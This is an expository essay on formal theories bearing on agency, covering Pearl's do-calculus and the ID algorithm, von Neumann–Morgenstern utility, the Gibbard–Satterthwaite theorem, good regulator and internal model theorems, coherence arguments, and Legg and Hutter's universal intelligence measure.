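A causal diagram consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from X to Y means that X may influence Y directly. Each variable is a function, of any form, of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and of a random disturbance independent of all the other disturbances. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence. In Pearl's diagram for the oats, no arrow runs from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield, because the researcher believes that those eelworms harm the crop only through the ones present later.

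An intervention that sets X to the value x replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In 1995 Pearl wrote this with a mark over the letter, and people now write do(x). P(y | x) is the probability of y given that X is observed to be x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when an intervention sets X to x. For example, a storm is more likely than usual when a barometer's needle is low, but pushing the needle down doesn't change the chance of a storm.

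A researcher who has measured every variable in the diagram can calculate the effect of any intervention. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one factor for each variable, P(value | values of its parents), and an intervention on X removes the factor for X. James Robins had published a version of this formula in 1986. The difficulty comes from hidden variables, such as last year's eelworms.

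### Two models that no observation can tell apart

The effect of X on Y is identifiable from a diagram if the diagram and the probabilities of the observed variables determine P(y | do(x)). This means that any two models with the same diagram and the same observed probabilities, all above zero, must give the same P(y | do(x)). To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that give different values.

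The simplest case has a cause, an effect and a hidden common cause. In a hypothetical population, half of the people smoke, and 38% of smokers and 12% of nonsmokers get lung cancer. Smoking may cause cancer, and an unmeasured gene may cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine.

- In model A the gene does nothing. Half of the population smokes by chance, and smoking raises the risk of cancer from 12% to 38%.
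- In model B smoking does nothing. Half of the population has the gene, exactly those people smoke, and the gene raises the risk from 12% to 38%.

Both models fit the diagram, since an arrow permits an influence without requiring one. Both also produce the same records, no matter how many people the researcher examines. But if everybody had to smoke, 38% would get cancer in model A and 25% (the average of 38% and 12%) in model B. No statistical method can recover the effect of smoking from these records, because any method that is right for one model would be wrong for the other.

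### The three rules

The rules use a test called d-separation, which shows from the diagram alone which variables must be independent. A path between two variables is any series of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables W blocks a path in either of two ways:

- some variable on the path belongs to W, and the path's arrows do not both point into it;
- the path's arrows do both point into some variable on it, and neither that variable nor anything it influences belongs to W.

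The second case is less obvious. Rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn, and the two may be independent. But anyone who knows that the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off can infer that it rained, so knowing the state of the lawn makes the two dependent. W d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, and X and Y are then independent given W in every model with that diagram.

Pearl's rules concern any separate sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, where X or W may be empty.

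1. Dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X.
2. Exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows into those members of Z that do not influence W.

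(Whether a member of Z influences W is judged in the diagram without the arrows into X.)

All three rules remove the arrows into X, because setting X cuts it off from its usual causes. The second rule also removes the arrows out of Z, which leaves only the paths that could make Z and Y vary together without Z causing Y. If X and W block all of those paths, any remaining association between Z and Y is causal, so observing Z and setting Z give the same probabilities for Y. The third rule instead removes the arrows into Z, to represent setting Z. If no open path from Z to Y remains, setting Z makes no difference to Y.

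### The front-door formula

Suppose now that the researcher can also measure tar in people's lungs. The diagram has arrows from smoking (X) to tar (Z), from tar to cancer (Y), and from the hidden gene (U) to both smoking and cancer. It has no arrow from smoking straight to cancer, and none between the gene and tar. The aim is to turn P(y | do(x)) into an expression without "do". By ordinary probability,

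P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | do(x)) P(y | do(x), z).

1. P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), by the second rule. Without the arrows out of smoking, the only path from smoking to tar runs through the gene and cancer, and two arrows meet at cancer, which blocks it.
2. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), again by the second rule. Without the arrows into smoking and out of tar, no path joins tar and cancer.
3. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)), by the third rule. Without the arrows into smoking and tar, no path joins smoking and cancer.
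4. P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(z), x′) P(x′ | do(z)), by ordinary probability, where x′ runs over both values of smoking.
5. P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′), by the third rule, since setting the tar has no effect on whether people smoke.
6. P(y | do(z), x′) = P(y | z, x′), by the second rule, because the only path left between tar and cancer runs through smoking and the gene, and smoking blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

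P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′).

The second step adds do(z), even though the aim is to remove "do" terms, because the third step can delete do(x) only when do(z) is present.

Here are made-up figures for 1,000 people, with the same totals for smokers and non-smokers as before.

| Group | People | With cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Smokers without tar | 100 | 30 | 30% |
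| Non-smokers with tar | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Non-smokers without tar | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The inner sum gives the risk if everybody had tar, which is ½ × 40% + ½ × 20% = 30%, and the risk if nobody had it, which is ½ × 30% + ½ × 10% = 20%. Smoking gives 80% of people tar, and 20% have it without smoking. If everybody smoked, the risk would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%. If nobody did, it would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%. So smoking adds 6 percentage points to the risk, and the gene accounts for the other 20 points of the 26-point difference between smokers and non-smokers.

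Statisticians had usually advised against adjusting for anything that the treatment affects, as smoking affects tar. In this diagram, the effect can be calculated only by using such a variable, in two stages rather than by the standard adjustment. Pearl's method also gives a formula for the fumigants' total effect on the oat yield, using the treatment, the three eelworm counts and the yield. The effect would not be identifiable if a hidden factor influenced both the final count and the yield, but it would still be identifiable if the hidden factor instead influenced the second count and the yield, a difference few people could have seen unaided.

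### From rules to a decision procedure

In 1995 Pearl proved that the rules never lead to a false result, but he wrote that whether they were enough to derive every identifiable effect "remains an open question". Until someone answered that question, a failed derivation could mean that the effect was not identifiable, that the researcher had not tried the right steps, or that the rules were too weak. Pearl's 2000 book included an algorithm inspired by the rules, but he and Jin Tian later showed that it missed some identifiable effects.

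Two papers independently settled the question in 2006 by proving that whenever an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the rules, with ordinary probability, reduces it to observed quantities. They were Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta's *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. The second paper also gave a graphical condition for when an effect is identifiable. Both proofs build on an algorithm by Tian. Huang and Valtorta proved that a version of it finds every identifiable effect, then showed that each of its steps follows from the second and third rules. They also showed that the first rule is redundant, since wherever it applies one can use the second and then the third instead.

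The algorithm for identifying causal effects always stops and returns either a formula or FAIL. A complete set of rules does not guarantee such an algorithm, since first-order logic has complete rules but no decision procedure.

Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, describes a modern form of the algorithm. A double-headed arrow between two observed variables stands for a hidden common cause, such as the one smoking and cancer share in the front-door diagram.

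1. Find the outcome and everything that influences it by a route that avoids the treatment. Here these are cancer and tar.
2. Sort these variables into groups connected by double-headed arrows. Cancer and tar have no such connection, so each forms a group of its own.
3. For each group, try to "fix" all the other variables in the diagram one by one, which means deleting every arrow into them. A variable can be fixed only if nothing that it influences is also connected to it by a chain of double-headed arrows.
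4. If this succeeds for every group, combine the results into a formula. Otherwise return FAIL.

For the group that contains only cancer, smoking can't be fixed first, because it influences cancer and has a double-headed arrow to it. Tar can be fixed first, which deletes the arrow from smoking to tar. Smoking then no longer influences cancer and can be fixed next. For the group that contains only tar, cancer is fixed first and then smoking, so the algorithm succeeds. If tar isn't measured, smoking is the only variable left to fix, but it is blocked for the same reason as before, and the algorithm returns FAIL. Deleting arrows never makes a variable harder to fix, so the order doesn't matter and the algorithm never has to undo a choice. Its running time therefore grows only modestly with the size of the diagram.

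When the algorithm gets stuck, the variables where it stopped form a pattern that Shpitser and Pearl called a hedge. For every hedge there are two models, like A and B above, that agree on the observations and disagree on the intervention. FAIL therefore means that no method can work out the effect from the diagram and the data alone. Any formula the algorithm does return is also proved correct, so it finds the effect whenever the diagram and the data determine it.

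In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl wrongly claimed that an effect is identifiable only if there is no hedge for it or for the effect of any smaller set of the treatments. Shpitser retracted this in 2023, after Ema Perković pointed out a counterexample in which the joint effect of two treatments is identifiable but the effect of one of them alone is not. The correct condition concerns only hedges for the effect in question, and the algorithm was correct despite the error.

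### Who has used it

Other researchers have extended this programme to new questions and new kinds of data. In the simplest extension, *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl (2006) proved that the rules are also complete for the effect of a treatment among people with some observed characteristic. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) determined exactly which counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened to the same people under another treatment, can be worked out from experiments. *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* covers cases in which researchers can't control the cause but can experiment on something else, as when they control people's diet to learn about the effects of cholesterol. *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables*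 (2024) gives a version of the hedge for data that come from only part of a population. *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (2026) studies the 2006 results further, and *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) extends them to data that are not independent samples from one source.

A result from decision theory bears more directly on agency. *Causality* (2018) starts from a decision maker whose preferences satisfy certain axioms and derives a causal diagram that represents those preferences. It then proves that, among ways of modelling what the decision maker expects from an intervention, only the do-operator makes the second and third rules complete.

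Statisticians took up the diagrams more slowly. In one of the comments *Biometrika* printed with the 1995 paper, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin wrote that they would stay somewhat sceptical until they saw convincing applications to substantive questions. Pearl complained much later that leading statisticians had rejected graphs as "non-scientific ad-hockery" and that large areas of research still did not use them.

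### Everything rests on the diagram

The same table of 1,000 people can support different conclusions about smoking. With the front-door diagram, smoking adds 6 percentage points to the risk of cancer. Another researcher might not believe in the gene and might think that smoking harms people directly as well as through tar. This researcher's diagram has arrows from smoking to tar, from tar to cancer and from smoking to cancer, with no hidden variable, and smoking then adds the full 26 points. Someone who believes in both the gene and the direct harm gets FAIL. All three diagrams would fit any table of these three variables perfectly, so more data of the same kind could never show which is right.

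Pearl wrote that the basic limitation of his methods is that the results depend on the causal assumptions in the graph, which observational studies usually can't test. The comments in *Biometrika* focused on the same point. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth thought researchers could rely on the front-door assumptions only in exceptional situations. Imbens and Rubin questioned these assumptions in the case of smoking, since smokers may be more likely to live in polluted cities or spend time with other smokers, and so have more tar in their lungs for reasons other than their own cigarettes. David Freedman thought the gain in clarity was appreciable, but wrote that to make real progress "those assumptions have to be tested".

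Pearl's defence was that every causal conclusion from observation needs some causal assumption, and that a diagram at least lets people see and dispute the assumptions. If pollution affected both smoking and tar, the diagram would need a double-headed arrow between them, so readers can see that it assumes no such effect. The defence is fair, but only up to a point, because a visible assumption can still be false, and a formula derived correctly from a wrong diagram can look more trustworthy than it is.

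Data can sometimes rule out a diagram. Some diagrams imply that certain variables are independent given others, and if those variables turn out to be dependent in the data, the diagram is wrong. Usually many diagrams remain, and *Causal identification under Markov equivalence* gives a complete algorithm for what can be worked out from the whole class of them. This gives nothing for the table above, because the three diagrams imply no independence that the data could contradict.

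The limit also depends on how much the user assumes about the functions. Suppose a trial assigns a drug at random but some patients don't take it, for reasons that also affect their recovery. The effect of taking the drug is not identifiable in general. If the effect is linear, meaning that each extra dose adds the same amount to the outcome, it can be identified from the random assignment with a formula that economists have long used. Two diagrams can contain different hidden variables and still make exactly the same effects identifiable, provided they reduce to the same arrows and double-headed arrows among the observed variables.

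### What this means for frames and classes of goals

Several formal concepts of agency also depend on something the user supplies. A Cartesian frame is a table with an agent's options as rows and the environment's options as columns, so somebody must first divide the world into agent and environment. Theorems about how often agents seek power refer to a class of goals, which somebody must also choose. The do-calculus has been fruitful despite depending on such a choice, but it had several advantages that a theory of agency may lack.

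The completeness theorem holds for every diagram, so people who disagree about the gene, and therefore about smoking, can accept the same theorem and the same algorithm. Likewise, people who disagree about where to draw an agent's boundary could all accept a theorem about agents that holds for every boundary. A theorem that holds only for the boundary its author drew is more like the theorem about the cat, which depended on a door that opens exactly half the time.

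Someone drawing a causal diagram who isn't sure whether an influence exists can safely include the arrow. The extra arrow may make an effect unidentifiable, but any formula derived from the fuller diagram remains correct if the arrow turns out to be unnecessary. (This doesn't help with doubts about which way an arrow points.) A theorem about all goals in a class allows similar caution, since it also holds for any smaller class inside it, and its author can therefore allow for uncertainty by making the class large. This doesn't work for a theorem about most goals in a large class, because the goals that a real system might have could all be among the exceptions, however large the class is.

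Finally, an experiment can show that a causal diagram is wrong. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared cancer patients who took vitamin C with others who did not, and concluded that it prolonged life. They had not assigned the treatment at random, but believed that the two groups were close to random samples, which amounts to assuming a diagram without a hidden common cause. A randomized trial in 1985 found no evidence of a benefit. It is much less clear what could show that a boundary between an agent and its environment is wrong. If any boundary is as legitimate as any other, a theorem that depends on one is about a choice of description. An author who thinks that some boundaries are mistaken has to explain what observation would reveal the mistake. An assumed class of goals is easier to check in principle, since the goals that training or evolution tends to produce are a matter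 of fact, but someone has to measure them. Some theorems of the 2020s avoid part of the problem by establishing that an agent that copes with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, so nobody has to supply one.

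## The first theorems about agents: utility, games and control, 1944 to 1976

Economists, voting theorists and control engineers proved theorems about agents decades before AI researchers asked for a formal concept of agency. They wrote about individuals, players, voters and regulators, all of which fit the everyday idea of an agent at least loosely. Agency may therefore already have a fruitful explication under another name. The best-known candidate is a set of preferences that satisfies certain axioms.

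### How a gamble fixes a utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Many economists had by then concluded that people's choices reveal only how they rank things, and that it means nothing to say how much more someone wants one thing than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, each of which yields various outcomes with known probabilities, and found that such choices reveal more than a ranking. In modern form, their axioms apply to any lotteries L, M and N:

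1. Completeness: the person prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the person likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, they like L at least as much as N.
3. Continuity: if the person prefers L to M and M to N, they are indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N.
4. Independence: if the person prefers L to M, they still do when someone mixes each of them with N in the same proportion.

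A representation theorem shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing some quantity, in this case expected utility. A person satisfies the four axioms exactly when some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. The person's choices determine u except for its zero and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius scale.

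Suppose that someone prefers £1,000 to £400, and £400 to nothing. Let u be 1 for £1,000 and 0 for nothing. By continuity, there is some chance of winning £1,000 that the person likes exactly as much as £400 for certain. If that chance is 60%, then u is 0.6 for £400. We can use this number to predict other choices, such as one between a coin toss that pays £400 or £1,000 and a 75% chance of £1,000. By independence, the person can treat the £400 as a 60% chance of £1,000. The coin toss is then as good as an 80% chance of £1,000 (half of 60% plus half of 100%), so they must prefer it. The general proof likewise replaces every outcome with an equivalent gamble between the best outcome and the worst.

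In these lotteries everyone knows the probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage started instead from a person's preferences between acts whose results depend on uncertain events, and derived both a utility function and the person's own probabilities. For example, someone who would rather have £100 if it rains tomorrow than £100 if a fair coin lands heads must think rain is more likely than not. Comparing bets on rain with bets on longer series of coin tosses fixes the person's probability of rain as precisely as one likes.

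A player in a game may choose at random, as people do in rock, paper, scissors, and the opponents then face lotteries. John Nash therefore used expected utility when he proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

### No voting rule always rewards honesty

People had complained about tactical voting for centuries before anyone proved it was unavoidable. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a points system in the eighteenth century, supposedly told critics he meant it only for honest men. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that no voting procedure could remove every incentive to vote insincerely.

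Suppose five voters choose between A, B and C. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Two voters put A first, two put B first, and the fifth ranks the candidates C, B, A. If everybody votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins, which is the worst result for the fifth voter. If the fifth voter puts B first instead, B wins.

A run-off between the top two candidates solves this problem, since the fifth voter's honest ballot then counts for B in the second round. But it creates another. Suppose that there are seven voters, with these true rankings:

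| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, C goes out on the tie-break and B beats A by four votes to three. If one of the first three voters instead submits the ranking C, A, B, then C has three first places and A and B have two each, so B goes out and A beats C by four to three. This voter has made their favourite win by ranking their least favourite first.

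Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those candidates always wins, or in some situation a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

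A standard proof starts with a rule under which no voter ever gains by lying. If a voter changes the winner from A to B by changing their ballot, the old ballot must have ranked A above B, since otherwise a voter with that true ranking would have gained by submitting the new one. By the same reasoning, the new ballot must rank B above A. So a winner can lose only if some voter moves a rival from below that winner to above. The rest of the proof shows that, with three or more possible winners, this condition gives one voter control of the result. It resembles the proof of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on combining individual rankings into a collective one.

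Some voting rules outside the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem give nobody a reason to lie. Majority rule is one when there are two candidates. With more candidates, honesty can still be safe if the possible preferences are limited. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a tax rate, each prefers rates closer to their ideal, and the median of their stated ideals wins. Someone who wants a rate below the median can change the result only by stating an ideal above it, which raises the rate. In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that use chance. He showed that if there are at least three candidates and any candidate whom everybody puts first must win, the only rules under which nobody gains by lying pick a voter at random, perhaps with unequal odds, and elect that voter's favourite. Voters compare lotteries when a rule uses chance, so the proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's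 utilities.

The theorem has also affected how people design institutions. In 2005 Boston replaced its method of assigning children to schools, after economists had shown that it rewarded parents for misstating their preferences. Under the new method, families lose nothing by reporting their preferences truthfully. This is possible because each family cares mainly about its own child's school, not the whole allocation.

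### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the brain works by carrying a small model of the outside world. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) noted that people had offered this idea only as a possibility, and set out to prove that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

Their theorem concerns a system S, a regulator R that acts on it, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They count regulation as successful when Z has the lowest possible entropy, meaning the outcome is as predictable as it can be. Suppose the system is the weather around a greenhouse, either cold or mild, and the regulator is a heater. The greenhouse stays at 20°C if the heater is on in cold weather or off in mild weather. The greenhouse falls to 5°C if the heater is off in cold weather.

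If an optimal regulator sometimes turned the heater on in cold weather and sometimes left it off, it would produce both temperatures. Always choosing the action that leads to the more common temperature would make the distribution more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator would not have been optimal. So in each state of the system, an optimal regulator takes only actions that lead to the same outcome. If there are several such actions, it can always use the same one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts as a function of the state, here "on if cold, off if mild", and Conant and Ashby count any such function as a model of the system. They concluded that there could "no longer be question" that the brain models its environment.

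The paper that introduced the theorem has been cited more than 1,700 times, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani lists works in neuroscience, psychology and robotics that cite it as proof that the brain or a robot needs an internal model. Most of these citations rely on the original paper's title, which claims much more than the theorem proves.

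The main problem is that a function need not depend on its input. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator and, by Conant and Ashby's definition, a model of the hole's location. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, but dismissed the others as unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that their proof lets the regulator see the state of the system directly, so a device that copies its input would count as a model. A reader objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that a regulator could minimize entropy by letting the streets fill with rubbish every day. Another reader answered that by "regulator" Conant and Ashby meant something that keeps things regular.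 That is a fair reading of their definition, but it gives no reason to think that a brain must meet that definition to keep its owner alive.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth asked when a regulator has to store a model, rather than just behave as if it had one. In his version, the regulator first receives some data X about the system and keeps a record M of it. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines its task, and it acts on M and Y alone. It must act optimally while keeping as little information as possible in M. The tasks must be varied enough that, whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the states of the system, the best action differs in at least one task.

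Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given X. If two values of X imply the same probabilities, the best action in each task is the same for both, so an M that differed between them would contain unnecessary information. If they imply different probabilities, some task requires different actions for them, so M must differ between them.

Suppose someone hears a weather forecast in the morning, may keep only a short note, and must decide in the afternoon whether to accept a bet on rain. If the bet could be at any odds, the note has to record the probability, because a bet worth taking only above 35% should be accepted after a forecast of 40% and refused after one of 30%. If the only possible bet is at even odds, the note only needs to record whether the probability is above half. The note need not include who gave the forecast unless that affects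 the probability.

This is a much better theorem, since M is now a record that the regulator physically keeps, and its content is what people usually mean by knowledge of a system. But real systems are seldom exactly optimal or store the least information possible. Wentworth was unsure whether his result for imperfect information held when the aim is to minimize entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case. Results on world models since 2021 have replaced exact optimality with bounds on regret.

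### The internal model principle

Control engineers reached a more exact answer in a different way. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 0°C outside, the room needs 2,000 watts to stay at a target of 20°C. A controller that supplies 900 watts for each degree of error settles at 18°C, where it supplies the 1,800 watts the room loses. At 9,900 watts per degree, it settles at 19.8°C. The error never reaches zero, because this controller supplies no heat when there is no error.

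The usual solution is an integrator, which adds up the error over time and sets the heat in proportion to the total. The total keeps changing until the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at 20°C. This remains true if someone opens a window and the room starts to lose 150 watts per degree. A constant 2,000 watts would also keep the room at 20°C, but only until the window opened.

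Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976 that, for linear systems, a controller that completely eliminates the error for every signal of some kind, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls, must respond to the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the signals. For a constant disturbance, the state of that process never changes, so the controller needs an integrator, which holds its value when its input is zero. If the outdoor temperature follows a daily sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of one day. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives both examples and points out that this principle requires a model of the outside process, not of the room.

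Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, explains that engineers had understood the use of integrators since work at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1930s. Research in the 1970s established that error feedback and an internal model are both necessary and sufficient for robust linear control. The principle therefore gives an exact limit for equipment that people already used.

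The principle holds because a controller driven by the error receives no new information once the error is zero. It must still cancel the disturbance from then on, so it has to generate the necessary output internally. Wonham turned this argument into a theorem about sets and functions, which also covers nonlinear systems. Under his assumptions, each state of the outside process corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the controller's states follow one another in the same way as those of the process.

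The internal model principle requires robustness or a substitute for it. Sontag observes in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* that a system whose error is always zero, whatever its input, contains no model of anything. Instead of robustness, he required that the system's output reflect sudden changes in its input, which is easier to check in living cells. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the activity of the enzymes that control its motors returns to its usual level after the concentration of an outside chemical changes and then stays constant. In a published model of this process, the total concentration of receptors changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the current activity and its usual level, so it acts as an integrator of that difference. Sontag describes the internal model principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

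The most general versions have drawbacks. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) calls one of the assumptions behind the abstract theorem "rather difficult to motivate". Thobani argues that the theorem's definition of a model is still too permissive, and gives the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock also serves as a clock, because it gives off radiation in a reliable pattern. Its position and the time together determine the height of the current wave. If one groups the rock's states by the wave height that accompanies them, the groups alternate exactly as the waves do, so the rock satisfies the definition.

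Here the person who does the grouping supplies all the knowledge of the waves. The linear theorem is much less open to this objection, because an engineer can find the integrator in a heating controller and disconnect it, and the error will return.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

None of these theorems identifies which physical systems are agents. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah argues that satisfying the axioms of expected utility excludes no behaviour at all. Shah was responding to an argument common in discussions of advanced AI. According to that argument, when a system violates the axioms, some other strategy never does worse than the system's own and in some cases is certain to do better, so capable systems should come to satisfy the axioms and therefore pursue goals.

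Any system maximizes expected utility for some utility function if each complete history of the world counts as an outcome. We can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the system behaves exactly as it actually does, and 0 to all others. This works for a cat that walks back and forth between the hall and the garden forever, and for a stone. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws the same conclusion, that any observed history is consistent with coherence.

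In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned another step, arguing that no theorem shows that agents who violate the axioms must end up with dominated strategies. Suppose someone prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but has no preference between B and either version. This violates completeness. The traditional warning is that the person might swap A for B and then B for the worse version of A. Thornley replied that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

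Defenders of the coherence arguments have mostly accepted the logic of Shah's objection. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the objection technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still reason to expect pressure towards goals from the coherence arguments.

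The axioms of expected utility rule out some behaviour once the outcomes are fixed in advance. In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices. One is between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The other is between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance of £5 million in the second. If the outcomes are sums of money, no utility function allows this. For the first choice, 0.11 × u(£1 million) must be greater than 0.10 × u(£5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and for the second it must be smaller. The conflict disappears if "nothing, after giving up a certain million" counts as a separate outcome, but then the theorem no longer predicts anything about these choices.

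Economists can often specify the outcomes without much dispute, because shops sell goods at known prices. Suppose someone buys four apples and one pear for £9 when apples cost £2 and pears £1, and buys one apple and four pears for £9 when the prices are swapped. Each time, the other basket would have cost only £6. If the person always wants more fruit, they must each time prefer the basket they bought to the other, so no utility function over baskets fits both purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function that increases with quantity exactly when it contains no such cycle of preferences, of any length.

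An animal or a machine does not come with a list of outcomes, and *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows the same difficulty with beliefs. The theorem covers any system that, together with its environment, can stay within some set of good states. An observer picks a collection of good joint states that the pair never leaves. Whenever the system is in state x, the observer credits it with the belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur alongside x in that collection. Because the pair never leaves the collection, these beliefs always change consistently with what the system senses. The observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, even a doorstop, which has one state and so one belief that never changes.

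Virgo and colleagues conclude that the observer has to choose where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. They suggest that one might compare such choices by scoring them, which is roughly what several proposed measures of goal-directedness do.

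## Measuring optimization and goal-directedness, 2007 to 2026

If an observer can attribute beliefs even to a doorstop, a useful theory has to rank such descriptions from good to bad. Several researchers have tried to do this with numerical measures. Some measure how well a system achieves goals, and others measure how much assuming a goal helps predict what the system will do. The most ambitious measure covers all goals instead of choosing one.

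### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then made each part of this phrase exact. An environment is anything computable that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, and never pays more than 1 in total. The goal is to collect the reward. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

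Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

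Legg and Hutter used their formula to rank some simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. An agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher. But this agent fails in an environment that gives a reward only when it presses a different button from last time, which an agent that remembers its recent actions can learn to do. In another environment, which has a playground slide, the reward in round k is 2^(−k−4) for resting at the bottom, zero for climbing, and 2^(−k) for sliding down. Over two rounds, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting, but an agent that looks only one round ahead never chooses to climb. In each case the more flexible agent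 scores higher, as one would hope.

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing which of the shorter programs ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype test that approximates the score.

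### How far the ranking depends on the reference machine

The formula contains one arbitrary choice, the reference machine. This choice hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity, because one universal machine can imitate another with a fixed program. Changing machines therefore changes K by at most a constant, however complex the thing described. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could still change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

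Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. Suppose that AIXI's first action is "left", and that an environment gives no reward ever if the first action is "left" and the maximum reward forever otherwise. This environment is computable, so it is already on the list. Some reference machine gives it 99% of the weight and shrinks all the other weights to fit into the remaining 1%. Under the measure this machine defines, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with "right" scores at least 0.99.

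They also showed that AIXI's behavior depends on the choice of universal machine. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine makes AIXI follow that policy almost exactly. Such a machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never discovers that deviating would not have ended its rewards. With a machine chosen to favor doing nothing, that policy scores close to the maximum on the corresponding measure of intelligence.

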